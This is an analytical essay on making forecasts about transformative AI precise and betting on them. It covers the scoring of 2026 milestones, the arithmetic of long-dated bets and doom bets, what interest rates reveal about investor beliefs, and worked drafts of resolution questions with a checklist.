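Cotra's forecasts for 2026 also included ten tasks without a numerical scale, an easier and a harder one in each of five areas. In January, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that AI had about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each harder one. The table shows how she scored the tasks on 13 August.

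| Area | Easier task (80%) | In August | Harder task (20%) | In August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
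| Designing games | Make a simple interactive story lasting two hours | Probably done | Make an excellent game lasting ten hours | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Unclear |

The Olympiad problem was the clearest success, since several AI systems got perfect scores in July. The wedding was the clearest failure, since there is obvious demand for AI wedding planners and Cotra was sure she would have heard of the first wedding that an AI had organised from start to finish.

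Two AI models helped Cotra with the scoring. Fable judged that an AI had probably already organised a birthday party, while Sol judged that this probably hadn't happened. Cotra leaned towards Sol, but thought an AI might be able to do it if someone spent more on the setup than a child's party justified. Her January rules had allowed spending roughly what a person would charge for the same work. They also left tasks that were hard to test to the judgement of friends who know the field. That is enough for a personal forecast, but someone betting money against her would want to know who those friends were.

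It remained unclear whether AI had met the journal paper forecast, because there were doubts about whether it could write up its results. Cotra had mostly been thinking about the mathematics itself, so she felt that AI had met the forecast "in spirit". The wording of the Slay the Spire 2 forecast had also changed. The January post compared AI with a top player, and the August post compared it with a top player who had practised for 50 hours. The change didn't affect the result this time, because AI was well short of both standards.

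Overall, Cotra judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. She had also given a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026. In August, in Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that she didn't necessarily think she should mechanically raise her probabilities for such extreme milestones because the easier ones had come early. She may well be right, but her January forecasts couldn't settle the question. She had recorded probabilities for each task and for the extreme milestones, but not how she would revise her probabilities for the extreme milestones if the tasks were achieved early.

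## Turning the disagreement into a bet

Cotra wrote and scored her own forecasts. In a bet, someone who disagrees also has money at stake, so they have a reason to check both the wording and the result.

Suppose someone risks an amount *R* to win *W*, and thinks she will win with probability *p*. Her average gain is *pW* − (1 − *p*)*R*, which is positive only if

*p* > *R* / (*R* + *W*)

In the growth bet, MacAskill risks $10,000 to win $40,000, so he needs a chance of winning above 10,000/50,000, or 20%, to expect a profit. In his bet with Marcus about ten AI tasks, Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so he needs a chance above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. In January 2025, Metaculus users put Brundage's chance of winning at 17%. At that chance, he would lose about $16,300 on average.

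Ruth puts the probability of transformative AI by the end of 2036 at 0.6, and Tom puts it at 0.2. They could bet at any break-even probability between the two. If Ruth risks $400 to win $600 from Tom, the break-even probability is 0.4, and each expects to gain $200 on average, by their own estimate.

### What the odds reveal

The odds give only a bound on each side's probability. If MacAskill and Moll care only about the money, MacAskill must put the probability of fast growth above 20% and Moll must put it below 20%. MacAskill's estimate could still be 25% or 90%, and Moll's could be 15% or 0.1%. People accept any odds better than the ones they consider fair, and they have no reason to tell an opponent how much better.

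Marcus and Brundage added a note to their bet saying that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence and that readers shouldn't infer Marcus's beliefs from them. Even someone who thought Brundage was 85% likely to win would expect to gain $1,300 by taking Marcus's side (0.15 × $20,000 − 0.85 × $2,000).

Brundage's side of the bet is also hard to interpret, because he can't save any money by winning. Both men have promised to donate their full stakes whatever happens, so the winner only chooses the charity. If Brundage thinks Marcus's favourite charity is nearly as good as his own, he has little to gain or lose. His break-even point is still 91%, because the possible gain and loss shrink in proportion, but he has less reason to care whether his probability is above or below it. He may care much more about his reputation for standing by what he has said.

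### When a dollar changes its value

The break-even rule assumes that a dollar is worth the same whoever wins. That is a reasonable assumption for a bet on an election, but not for one on transformative AI. Let *v* be the value of a dollar to the bettor if she wins, compared with its value if she loses. She now needs

*p* > *R* / (*R* + *vW*)

For someone on MacAskill's side of the growth bet, this gives:

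| Value of a dollar after fast growth (*v*) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 71% |

Explosive growth could make a dollar more or less useful to a bettor. People who have become much richer get less out of another dollar, but someone who has lost their job to AI may need it more. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, according to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*. He might think such charities will need money most during explosive growth, or that by then it will be too late for them to do much.

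This means two people can bet without disagreeing about the probability. Suppose MacAskill thinks a dollar would be worth twice as much after fast growth, and Moll thinks it would be worth half as much. MacAskill would take the bet if he thought the probability was above 11%, and Moll would take the other side if he thought it was below 33%, so they could bet even if both thought it was 25%.

The growth bet adjusts all payments for inflation, which preserves their purchasing power but doesn't account for a dollar mattering less to a richer winner. Its rule for early settlement does more to limit this problem. If a dollar's value to the winner is inversely proportional to income, one year of 15% growth raises the break-even probability only from 20% to 22%. Ten years of 30% growth would raise it to 78%, but MacAskill's side would have collected long before then.

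Another remedy is to set the stakes in shares instead of dollars, as the economist Bryan Caplan describes in *Explosive Growth Bet*. In 2023 he bet Matthew Barnett that world output would not exceed 130% of its previous yearly peak in any year before 2043. Caplan stands to lose $2,000 and Barnett $500, both measured in shares of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, bought at the start. Caplan reasoned that if Barnett is right, $2,000 will be a trivial sum by 2043.

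Suppose share prices rise tenfold if growth explodes and threefold if it doesn't. Barnett then wins $20,000 or loses $1,500, and he would break even at a 7% probability of explosive growth if a dollar were worth the same to him in both cases. If a dollar is worth only 0.3 times as much to him after the explosion, his break-even probability returns to 20%. Indexing to shares therefore compensates Barnett exactly if the value of a dollar falls in proportion as share prices rise, but overcompensates him if shareholders get rich while he doesn't.

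Caplan describes another of his bets in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in some year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky would break even with a 17% chance of winning if money kept its value. But he would collect only in a very rich world or a ruined one, so the money could be worth more or less by then.

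A bet about the route to transformative AI avoids most of this difficulty. Ruth and Ines could bet on whether it descended from language models, and call the bet off if it doesn't arrive by the end of 2036. They would settle the bet in a transformed world whoever wins, so *v* is about 1 even if a dollar has lost most of its value. The stakes might end up trivial, but the odds could still be taken at face value.

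### Paying in advance

Someone who expects AI to kill everyone can't collect on a bet after being proved right, so Caplan paid in advance when he bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of that view, in January 2017. According to *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan paid $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Doubling money in 13 years takes a return of 5.5% a year, so Caplan considered it mainly a bet that interest rates would stay below that.

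Vasco Grilo used the same design for a much larger bet with Greg Colbourn, who thought AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of causing doom. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) reports that Grilo paid €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay Grilo, or an organisation of his choice, €20,000 in January 2028, adjusted for American inflation since April 2024.

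Grilo assumed that he could otherwise have earned 5% a year above inflation, which would have turned the €10,000 into about €12,000. To break even, he therefore needs to receive 60% of the €20,000 on average. He put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year, so nearly all of his risk is that Colbourn won't pay. Assuming he could earn the same return, Colbourn would gain on average if the chance of doom before 2028 was above 40%. He said he thought there was about a 50% chance he would never have to repay.

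One reader objected that Colbourn should have taken out a loan. A bank can't collect after the end of the world either, so whatever the probability of doom, the choice between a loan and the bet depends only on which costs less. Repaying double after three years and eight months amounts to borrowing at 21% a year above inflation. Colbourn answered that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income, and that loans against his cryptocurrency cost about 10% and had risks of their own. His main financial argument was that €10,000 would do far more good at PauseAI in 2024 than €20,000 in 2028. He also wanted to show publicly that he meant what he said.

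He has since made a smaller bet with Caplan, who paid him $250 for a promise of $500, adjusted for inflation, at the start of 2030. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) argues that people who expect doom should borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, but says he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. Colbourn's difficulty in getting a loan partly explains this. Another reason is that a person who puts the chance of doom at 50% also sees an even chance of surviving and having to repay the debts.

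Payment in advance can also work for transformative AI that kills nobody. Tom could give Ruth $1,000 now, while she still knows what it can buy, and she could repay a larger sum in 2037 if transformative AI had not arrived. Tom puts the chance of that at 80% and Ruth at 40%. If they can both earn 3% a year above inflation, the $1,000 would grow to $1,344 in ten years. Ignoring changes in the value of money, Tom gains on average if the repayment is above 1,344/0.8 = $1,680, and Ruth gains if it is below 1,344/0.4 = $3,360. They could settle on $2,500.

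### Making sure the loser pays

A bettor who isn't sure of being paid needs better odds. If MacAskill thought there was only an 80% chance that Moll would pay, his break-even point would rise from 20% to 24%.

Escrow, in which a third party holds the stakes, removes most of this risk but ties up the money. If Moll had to lock away $40,000 without interest until early 2034, and could otherwise earn 3% a year above inflation, he would give up about $9,800 for the chance to win $10,000. An escrow account that paid interest would largely make up for the lost earnings. The bettors chose to rely on honour and reputation instead of escrow.

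Escrow also defeats the purpose of paying in advance. If Colbourn had locked up €20,000 to get €10,000 for PauseAI, he would have had €10,000 less to spend before 2028 than if he had never bet. He considered offering his house as security, but had heard that such a contract probably wouldn't be enforceable, so Grilo was relying mostly on Colbourn's word.

Long bets also need a rule for what happens if a bettor dies. Caplan and Barnett agreed to call theirs off if either of them dies. Yudkowsky's terms pass his debt to his main heir if that heir inherits more than $200 from him. Caplan and Karnofsky agreed that a death or incapacity would cancel the payment, but substitute judges would still name a winner. This last rule seems best for anyone who mainly wants to know who was right.

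Barnett and Besiroglu offered to replace their long bet on AI milestones with a series of two-year contracts, because people care less about money they won't receive for years. The loser can also shorten the wait by conceding as soon as the result is clear, as Barnett did before he had strictly lost. Caplan and Karnofsky made this a rule, requiring payment and a public concession within three months.

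### What interest rates say about investors' beliefs

Bond prices might show whether investors expect transformative AI, because lending money for decades is a bet on the future. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made this argument, real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or the market was badly wrong.

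Their reasoning is that people who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and may want to borrow. Lenders then have to offer savers a higher rate. People who expect to be dead have even less reason to save. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), they use a standard formula:

*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *σ* measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. Impatience and the risk of extinction both raise *ρ*. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

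A smaller chance of transformation has a smaller effect. Suppose that a ten-year bond would pay 1.5% a year above inflation if nobody expected transformative AI. Investors then come to believe that, with probability *p*, money will be worthless to them by the time the bond is repaid, because they will be either dead or so rich that they want for nothing. They will ask for a rate *r* such that

(1 + *r*)¹⁰ = 1.015¹⁰ / (1 − *p*)

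If *p* is 20%, the rate is about 3.8%. The actual rate on ten-year American bonds was 2.92% on 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). That would make *p* about 13%. But nobody can observe what the rate would have been without AI, and if it were 2.5%, *p* would be only 4%.

Real interest rates have risen since people first used them as evidence against short timelines. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cited a 30-year real rate of 1.6% in May 2023. In August 2026 the US Treasury sold 30-year inflation-protected bonds at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest since it resumed selling them in 2010 (Tipswatch, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, 2026). Anyone who found the low rate persuasive should presumably give the higher one some weight too.

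The rise in bond yields may not be strong evidence that investors expect transformative AI, because there are other explanations. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) lists government deficits, expected rises in central bank rates, strong growth and heavy borrowing by AI companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, double the total for 2025. That borrowing pushes up rates even if lenders don't expect transformative AI. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) attributes the rise to deficits instead, because long-term rates hardly moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November.

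A more serious problem is that economists disagree about whether transformative AI should raise rates at all. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that people may save more as a precaution if AI makes the future much more uncertain. Nicholas Decker argues in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) that if goods improve greatly without costing more, a dollar will buy more satisfaction later, so people will want to save it. For example, someone who expected a drug in 2040 to add 30 healthy years to their life would have a very good reason to save for it.

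The gains may also go to relatively few people. Caleb Maresca's model, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), allows for differences between households. In his main scenario, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Households that expect to lose out from AI would want safe bonds even if the economy as a whole was growing fast.

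The best evidence on how markets react to AI news suggests that interest rates fall. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) looked at American bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term rates fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus users predicted that AGI would arrive sooner, which suggests that investors were reacting to AI progress.

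In the simplest model, this means investors came to expect slower growth, or saw extinction or limitless abundance as less likely. That would be an odd response to good news about AI. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that investors expected faster growth and therefore considered government debt safer. When growth rises, the American government collects much more tax but spends only a little more. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would lower ordinary Treasury rates by about 0.7 percentage points if markets fully took it into account. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't distinguish between such explanations with their data.

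An investor who thinks the market is underestimating AI could still bet that interest rates will rise, without finding an opponent like Moll. She would also get paid as soon as other investors changed their minds, probably well before the value of money changed. But she could be right about AI and still lose money because rates fell.

### Whether a bet is worth making

The growth bet shows how an opponent can help find gaps in a forecast's terms. Moll proposed a bet on 14 August 2026, and the two sides negotiated the terms in public. The next day Moll raised the clause that excludes recoveries from a recession, and MacAskill raised the one that counts only humans in the population. Each had noticed a way he could lose without being wrong about the economy. A person writing a forecast alone has less reason to look for such gaps.

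A bet also makes insincere claims costly. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) calls betting "a tax on bullshit", though it adds that neither side of this bet was guilty of any. Refusing to bet is poor evidence of insincerity, however, because a student may be unable to afford a $10,000 stake that is trivial to an investor. People may also refuse because they dislike risk, need their savings, or don't trust the other side to pay.

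Accepting a bet can be misleading too. Some readers of Grilo's post complained that when people take financially bad bets to publicise a cause, bets become weaker evidence of what people believe. Colbourn's case is less troubling because he is open about his motives, but other bettors may not be. Money can also give people a reason to influence the result. Karnofsky generously agreed to let Caplan judge their bet, but strangers with larger stakes could hardly rely on that arrangement.

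A recorded probability shows what people think better than a bet does. It requires no money, so people who can't afford to bet can give one, and it distinguishes someone at 25% from someone at 90%. Bettors can easily publish their probabilities along with the stakes. If MacAskill had written down 25% and Moll 1%, anyone could score both forecasts in 2034, whereas the stakes alone show at most which side of 20% each man was on.

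## A full set of questions, drafted and tested

MacAskill and Moll could bet only because they had agreed on exactly what would count as fast growth. Someone who says in December 2026 that large language models will lead to transformative AI within ten years needs equally exact terms, even if no money is involved. The five questions below could replace that claim. Three have a deadline of 31 December 2036, and two resolve by the end of 2028. Other thresholds would be just as defensible.

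### Advice from people who write questions

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell writers to define their terms without worrying about being pedantic, describe borderline cases, and explain what happens if a source stops publishing. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* advises against questions that depend on someone using particular words, because public figures under pressure tend to choose vague ones. Brockman's remarks about the "AGI era" are a good example. Writers should also decide whether they are forecasting what a source will publish or the fact it is supposed to measure.

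McCaslin and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute drafted several versions of each question. They compared how much of the original idea each version kept, when it would give a false yes or a false no, how practical it was to resolve, and how hard it was to read. For example, they turned a worry about AI taking away people's power into five measurable conditions, one of which was AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year.

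A false yes can come from an event nobody had in mind. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* gives the example of a question on whether an incident in the South China Sea, a politically contested area, would cause deaths. A battleship accidentally running over a fishing boat would have counted.

Even careful writers produce questions that nobody can resolve. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) put the historical share of void questions on Metaculus at about 8% in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. They had AI agents write 1,499 questions, and an expert checked 100 of them. Three should have been void because the data were unavailable, and in two of these the named sources had never published the required figures.

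If five questions each had an independent 8% chance of being void, the chance that at least one would be void is 34%. The risk is probably higher for ten-year questions, since the questions written by the AI agents ran for only about three months.

### The first draft

As *Systematizing epistemics* recommends, each question begins with its intent, which the resolver may need when the wording doesn't settle the answer. All deadlines are at 23:59 UTC.

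> *Capability.* Will an AI system be able to do remote work about as well as professionals by 31 December 2036?
>
> *Intent.* This question is meant to test whether AI can do most of the work that people do through a computer.
>
> *Criterion.* The answer is yes if a commercially available AI system, working without human help and costing no more than professionals, gets at least 90% as many jobs accepted as they do.
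>
> *Definitions.* A job is a piece of paid work that takes a person between an hour and a month and needs only a computer. A professional has at least five years' experience of such work. Reviewers, who don't know who did the job, accept it if they would pay for it without asking for corrections.
>
> *Source.* In a trial, the system and professionals do the same 200 jobs, drawn at random from those that clients paid freelancers to do in 2036. The panel will consider evidence published up to 31 December 2038.
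>
> *Resolver.* A panel of five decides by majority. Each side names two members, and those four choose the fifth before anyone forecasts.
>
> *Fallback.* If nobody pays for the trial, the panel relies on other published evidence.
>
> *Void.* The question is void if the panel dissolves.

If reviewers accept 170 of the professionals' jobs, the system needs 153.

*Growth.* Will American output per person rise by 15% in a year by the end of 2036? The question is meant to show whether the economy has started to grow far faster than ever before. The answer is yes if real GDP per person in any quarter from 2027 to 2036 is at least 15% above its highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier. Only human beings count as people, and AI need not have caused the growth. The question's administrator, who is not allowed to bet on it, decides the answer from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's third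 estimate for each quarter. If a third estimate has not appeared by 31 December 2037, the administrator uses the latest estimate. The question is void if the Bureau stops publishing the series.

The next question applies to the first system that meets the capability criterion.

> *Route.* What part did language models play in that system?
>
> *Intent:* To find out whether language models were enough, needed something new, or were replaced by another approach.
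>
> *Criterion:* The answer is "suffice" if the system's main network began as a language model and the system depended only on techniques on the attached list. It is "main component" if the main network began as a language model but the system also depended on a technique not on the list. Otherwise it is "neither".
>
> *Definitions:* The main network is the one whose replacement by a weaker network would most reduce the number of accepted jobs. It began as a language model if more than half the computing in its pre-training went into predicting text, including code. The system depended on a technique if it would have needed at least 100 times as much computing without that technique. The list contains every technique published before this question opened.
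>
> *Source:* Technical documents, and whatever the developer shows the panel in confidence.
>
> *Resolver:* The capability panel.
>
> *Fallback:* If the definitions don't settle the matter, the panel follows the most similar of the attached example cases.
>
> *Void:* If the capability question does not resolve yes, or the panel cannot establish how the main network began.

The attached examples would be the six systems used earlier to compare criteria for descent, with the answer for each.

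> *Jobs by 2028.* Will an AI system get at least 75% as many jobs accepted as professionals do by 31 December 2028?
>
> *Intent:* This question gives an early sign of the answer to the capability question.
>
> *Criterion and definitions:* These are the same as for the capability question, with 75% in place of 90%.
>
> *Source:* The panel will use a trial of 100 jobs in October and November 2028, drawn in the same way from that year's work.
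>
> *Resolver:* The capability panel will answer by 31 December 2028.
>
> *Fallback:* The panel may use another published trial with at least 100 real jobs.
>
> *Void:* The question is void if there is no such trial or the panel does not answer in time.

> *Learning by 2028.* Will a language model learn an unfamiliar office job as well as people do by 31 December 2028?  
> *Intent:* The question tests whether language models can keep learning at work.  
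> *Criterion:* The answer is yes if, on the last 50 of 300 tasks, the system makes no more errors than the median of ten human trainees.  
> *Definitions:* The system's main network must have begun as a language model, as defined in the route question. The job is at an imaginary firm whose rules appear nowhere outside the trial. Nobody gets a manual, and after each task the system and the trainees are told only what they did wrong. The system may keep notes or change its weights.  
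> *Source:* The panel will use a trial held in October and November 2028.  
> *Resolver:* The capability panel will answer by 31 December 2028.  
> *Fallback:* The panel may use another published trial that compares a language model with at least ten people on unpublished material.  
> *Void:* The question is void if there is no such trial or the panel does not answer in time.

This draft departs from Metaculus' advice in several places. Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. Reviewing the capability trial would take 600 hours if three reviewers each spent half an hour on each of the 400 pieces of work. The professionals would also cost $200,000 if the average job took 20 hours at $50 an hour. Somebody would need to set that money aside when the question opened, because other evidence is a poor substitute for the trial.

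The guidelines also reserve decisions for Metaculus staff, although Metaculus can assign especially important questions to a named individual or group. The *Question Approval Checklist* advises against making one question depend on another, because readers may overlook details in the question it depends on. The route question has to depend on the capability question, so the two should appear together in full.

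### Eight imagined futures

The table shows how the first draft would resolve in eight futures. Growth stays below 15% except where noted, and all the events happen after the two early questions have resolved.

| Imagined future | Capability | Growth | Route | Is this reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per person falls by 22% in a deep recession and then rises by 18% in a year. AI does half as many jobs as professionals. | No | No | Void | Yes |
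| AI could do nearly all office work, but the law bars anyone from selling or using it for that. | No | No | Void | No, because the ability exists |
| A company finishes a decisive system in 2035, uses it only in its own laboratory, and opens its records in 2037. | No | No | Void | No, for the same reason |
| A hybrid passes the trial. Its developers pre-trained it on text and replaced most of its attention layers with state-space layers. | Yes | No | Suffice | Yes |
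| Language-model agents discover a new learning method and use it to train a network on video, which passes the trial. | Yes | No | Neither | Debatable |
| A system would pass, but the panel dissolves in 2035. | Void | No | Void | No |
| A text-trained system that uses only listed techniques passes. Output per person rises by 16% in 2033, and the Bureau drops the statistic in 2034. | Yes | Void | Suffice | No, because the growth had already happened |
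| AI kills everyone in 2035. | None | None | None | No, but nobody is left to object |

After the recession, output per person is still 8% below its old peak, so the rebound doesn't count. The hybrid is scored "suffice" because state-space layers were already in use in 2026. The other six futures reveal problems with the questions, and rewording can't solve all of them.

### Repairing the wording

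| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | "a commercially available AI system" | "an AI system that existed in working form by the deadline, whether or not anyone could lawfully buy or use it. The panel must have tested it or inspected its test records by 31 December 2038" |
| Capability | "drawn at random from those that clients paid freelancers to do in 2036" | "newly written in 2036 for the remote occupations of 2026, in proportion to what clients spent on each in 2026" |
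| Capability and route | "If the panel dissolves" | "If neither the panel nor any of three reserve judges, named in order when the question opened, has answered by 31 December 2039" |
| Growth | "If the Bureau stops publishing the series" | "If the series ends before any quarter has qualified, and neither an official successor nor the panel can supply the missing figures. A yes remains valid if the series ends later" |
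| Route | No rule about inventors | "Who or what invented a technique does not affect the answer. The panel states separately whether language-model agents proposed it" |
| All three | No rule about catastrophe | "Forecasts assume that somebody can answer by 31 December 2039. Forecasters separately state the chance that AI will leave nobody able to. Nobody scores this answer" |

Dropping "commercially available" makes the capability question resolve yes in the futures with the ban and the laboratory. It still resolves no if the company keeps its records closed until 2039.

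The change to the choice of jobs fixes a mistake that doesn't show up in any of the eight futures. Suppose clients start using AI for 95% of remote work and pay freelancers only for the 5% that AI can't do. A random draw from the freelance jobs of 2036 would then contain only jobs that AI fails at, so a system that was doing nearly all remote work would score zero. Writing new jobs for the occupations of 2026 avoids this. The 2028 trial needs the same change, with jobs written that year.

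Reserve judges need a deadline for taking over, since people can neglect questions without formally giving them up. According to *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, someone who had written many overdue AI questions promised to resolve up to 40 of them within weeks, but had not done so 18 months later.

The answer for the network trained on video remains "neither", although enthusiasts could fairly say that language models had made the discovery. If that counted, almost any system of the 2030s would qualify. The panel does at least credit language models with the invention in its separate statement.

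Nobody can judge a question after everyone has died, however it is worded. Parallel Forecast points out that forecasters get the best score on a question about the world ending by giving the lowest probability the platform allows. Readers can correct for this with the extra number in the draft, the forecaster's probability that AI leaves nobody alive to judge. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a capable system at 0.5 and thinks that half of those futures leave nobody alive to judge, while every other future leaves a judge. Among the futures with a judge, the probability of a capable system is 0.25/0.75, or about 0.33, which is the honest answer to the capability question. Readers can recover the original number using the stated 0.25 chance that AI leaves nobody, since 0.75 × 0.33 + 0.25 ≈ 0.5.

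Strangers should try answering the repaired questions before they open to forecasters. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* suggests reading the reasons that AI forecasters give for their answers, and the same check works with people. If forecasters argue about what a question means instead of what will happen, the wording isn't ready. The writer should also check that the short version of each question still matches the rules. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* mentions a student-debt market where many traders lost money, as an example of how hard it is to write clear rules and a short version that matches them.

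Once forecasting starts, any clarification should go into a dated log, for which there is a place in Metaculus' *Question Template*.

### Two people who disagree

Helen would happily say that language models will lead to transformative AI within ten years, and Marek would deny it. They give the repaired questions these probabilities:

| | Helen | Marek |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs by 2028 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
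| Capability, given yes on jobs by 2028 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Capability, given no on jobs by 2028 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Capability overall | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Growth, given capability | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Growth, given no capability | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Growth overall | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Language models suffice, given capability | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Main component, given capability | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Neither, given capability | 0.10 | 0.55 |
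| Learning by 2028 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

Each person's three route answers add up to 1. The overall figures also follow from the conditional ones:

- Helen, capability: 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.70
- Marek, capability: 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.30
- Helen, growth: 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.02 ≈ 0.22
- Marek, growth: 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.01 ≈ 0.04

Helen's answers to the learning and route questions are consistent. The route question applies only if a capable system arrives, and in those futures she thinks the chance of a yes on learning is 0.75. She puts the chance that language models suffice at 0.50 after a yes and 0.30 after a no, which gives 0.75 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.45, the figure in the table. An easy mistake is to use her overall 0.65 for the learning question instead of 0.75, which gives 0.43 and makes her answers look inconsistent.

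Helen was confident of the original sentence, but her probability for it depends on what "transformative" means. If it means meeting the capability criterion, and "from large language models" means either "suffice" or "main component", she gives the sentence 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63. If "transformative" also requires 15% growth, as it does on one common reading, and the route makes no difference to growth, she thinks the sentence is probably false, with a probability of 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.90 ≈ 0.19.

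They will know the result of the jobs trial by the end of 2028. Their forecasts on capability would move to 0.80 and 0.70 after a yes, which is close to agreement, and to 0.55 and 0.20 after a no, which is almost as far apart as they are now. Because they wrote down these revisions in advance, Marek would find it awkward to dismiss a yes as just another benchmark.

### Three ways it could turn out

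The next table gives the probabilities that each of them assigned to three complete sets of answers for 2036. It again assumes that, once a capable system exists, the route to it doesn't affect growth.

| Capability, growth, route | Helen | Marek | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, no, void | 0.29 | 0.69 | 2.4 to 1 for Marek |
| Yes, no, main component | 0.22 | 0.09 | 2.3 to 1 for Helen |
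| Yes, yes, neither | 0.021 | 0.017 | 1.3 to 1 for Helen |

Suppose that by 2036 language models write nearly all software and most offices employ fewer people. In the trial, reviewers accept 170 of the professionals' jobs and 125 of the best system's. Output per person never grows by more than 4% in a year. Under the original sentence, Helen and Marek would both claim to have been right. Helen would point to the offices and say that language models had transformed the world, while Marek would say that 4% growth is not an industrial revolution.

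Under the draft, only Marek can claim victory, because the capability and growth questions both resolve no and he gave each of those answers a higher probability than Helen did. Helen should become less confident in the views behind her forecast, but not abandon them, since she had given this result a 29% chance. Marek hasn't learned whether he was right that language models are the wrong route, because that question is void.

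In the second outcome, a text-trained system passes the trial with the help of a learning method invented in 2031, but growth stays ordinary. Helen was closer on capability, by 2.3 to 1, and on the route, by 0.45 to 0.35. Marek was closer on growth, by 0.90 to 0.70. Marek should conclude that he underestimated the machines. Helen should take the obstacles between capable machines and rapid growth more seriously, and accept that the familiar techniques weren't enough, which she had thought as likely as not, given a capable system.

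In the third outcome, a system that learned mainly from video causes explosive growth. The overall ratio is almost even, but Helen and Marek can still learn a lot from the separate ratios. Helen was closer by 2.3 to 1 on capability and 3 to 1 on growth, while Marek was closer by 5.5 to 1 on the route. She should keep her expectations about the economy and rethink her views on language models, and he should do the reverse. Under the original sentence, which combines the event with the route, Marek would simply have been right.

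### Checklist

1. Write down who needs the forecast, what they would do differently after a yes, and how much time they would need.
2. Choose an event that would give them that time. Decide whether it concerns what AI can do, how widely people use it, or what it does to society.
3. Replace "within ten years" with a date and a time zone.
4. Write a criterion with numbers. For a test, include the number of trials, the permitted failures, the cost limit and the allowed setup.
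5. Ask about the route separately. Define descent from language models, apply the definition to several realistic systems, and publish the answers.
6. Name the source. Say whether the question is about what the source will publish or the fact it measures.
7. Name the resolver and the reserves, with a date by which each must answer. Set aside money for any test.
8. Give separate deadlines for the event and the evidence. Add a fallback for every source, and say when the question is void.
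9. Test the wording on imagined futures. Include a false yes, a false no, a secret success, a success so complete that it spoils the measurement, and a catastrophe. Repair whatever gives an unreasonable answer.
10. Ask a few strangers to forecast and explain their reasons. Rewrite anything whose meaning they argue about.
11. Freeze the text and log any later clarification.
12. Ask each person for separate probabilities of the event and the route, then check that all their answers are consistent.
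13. Add early questions to which the two sides give different probabilities. Record now how each answer would change their forecasts.
14. If they want to bet, agree on the odds, what happens if money changes its value, and how the loser will pay. Publish their probabilities as well as the stakes.
15. On the resolution date, publish the answer to each question beside the original forecasts, including any that are void.
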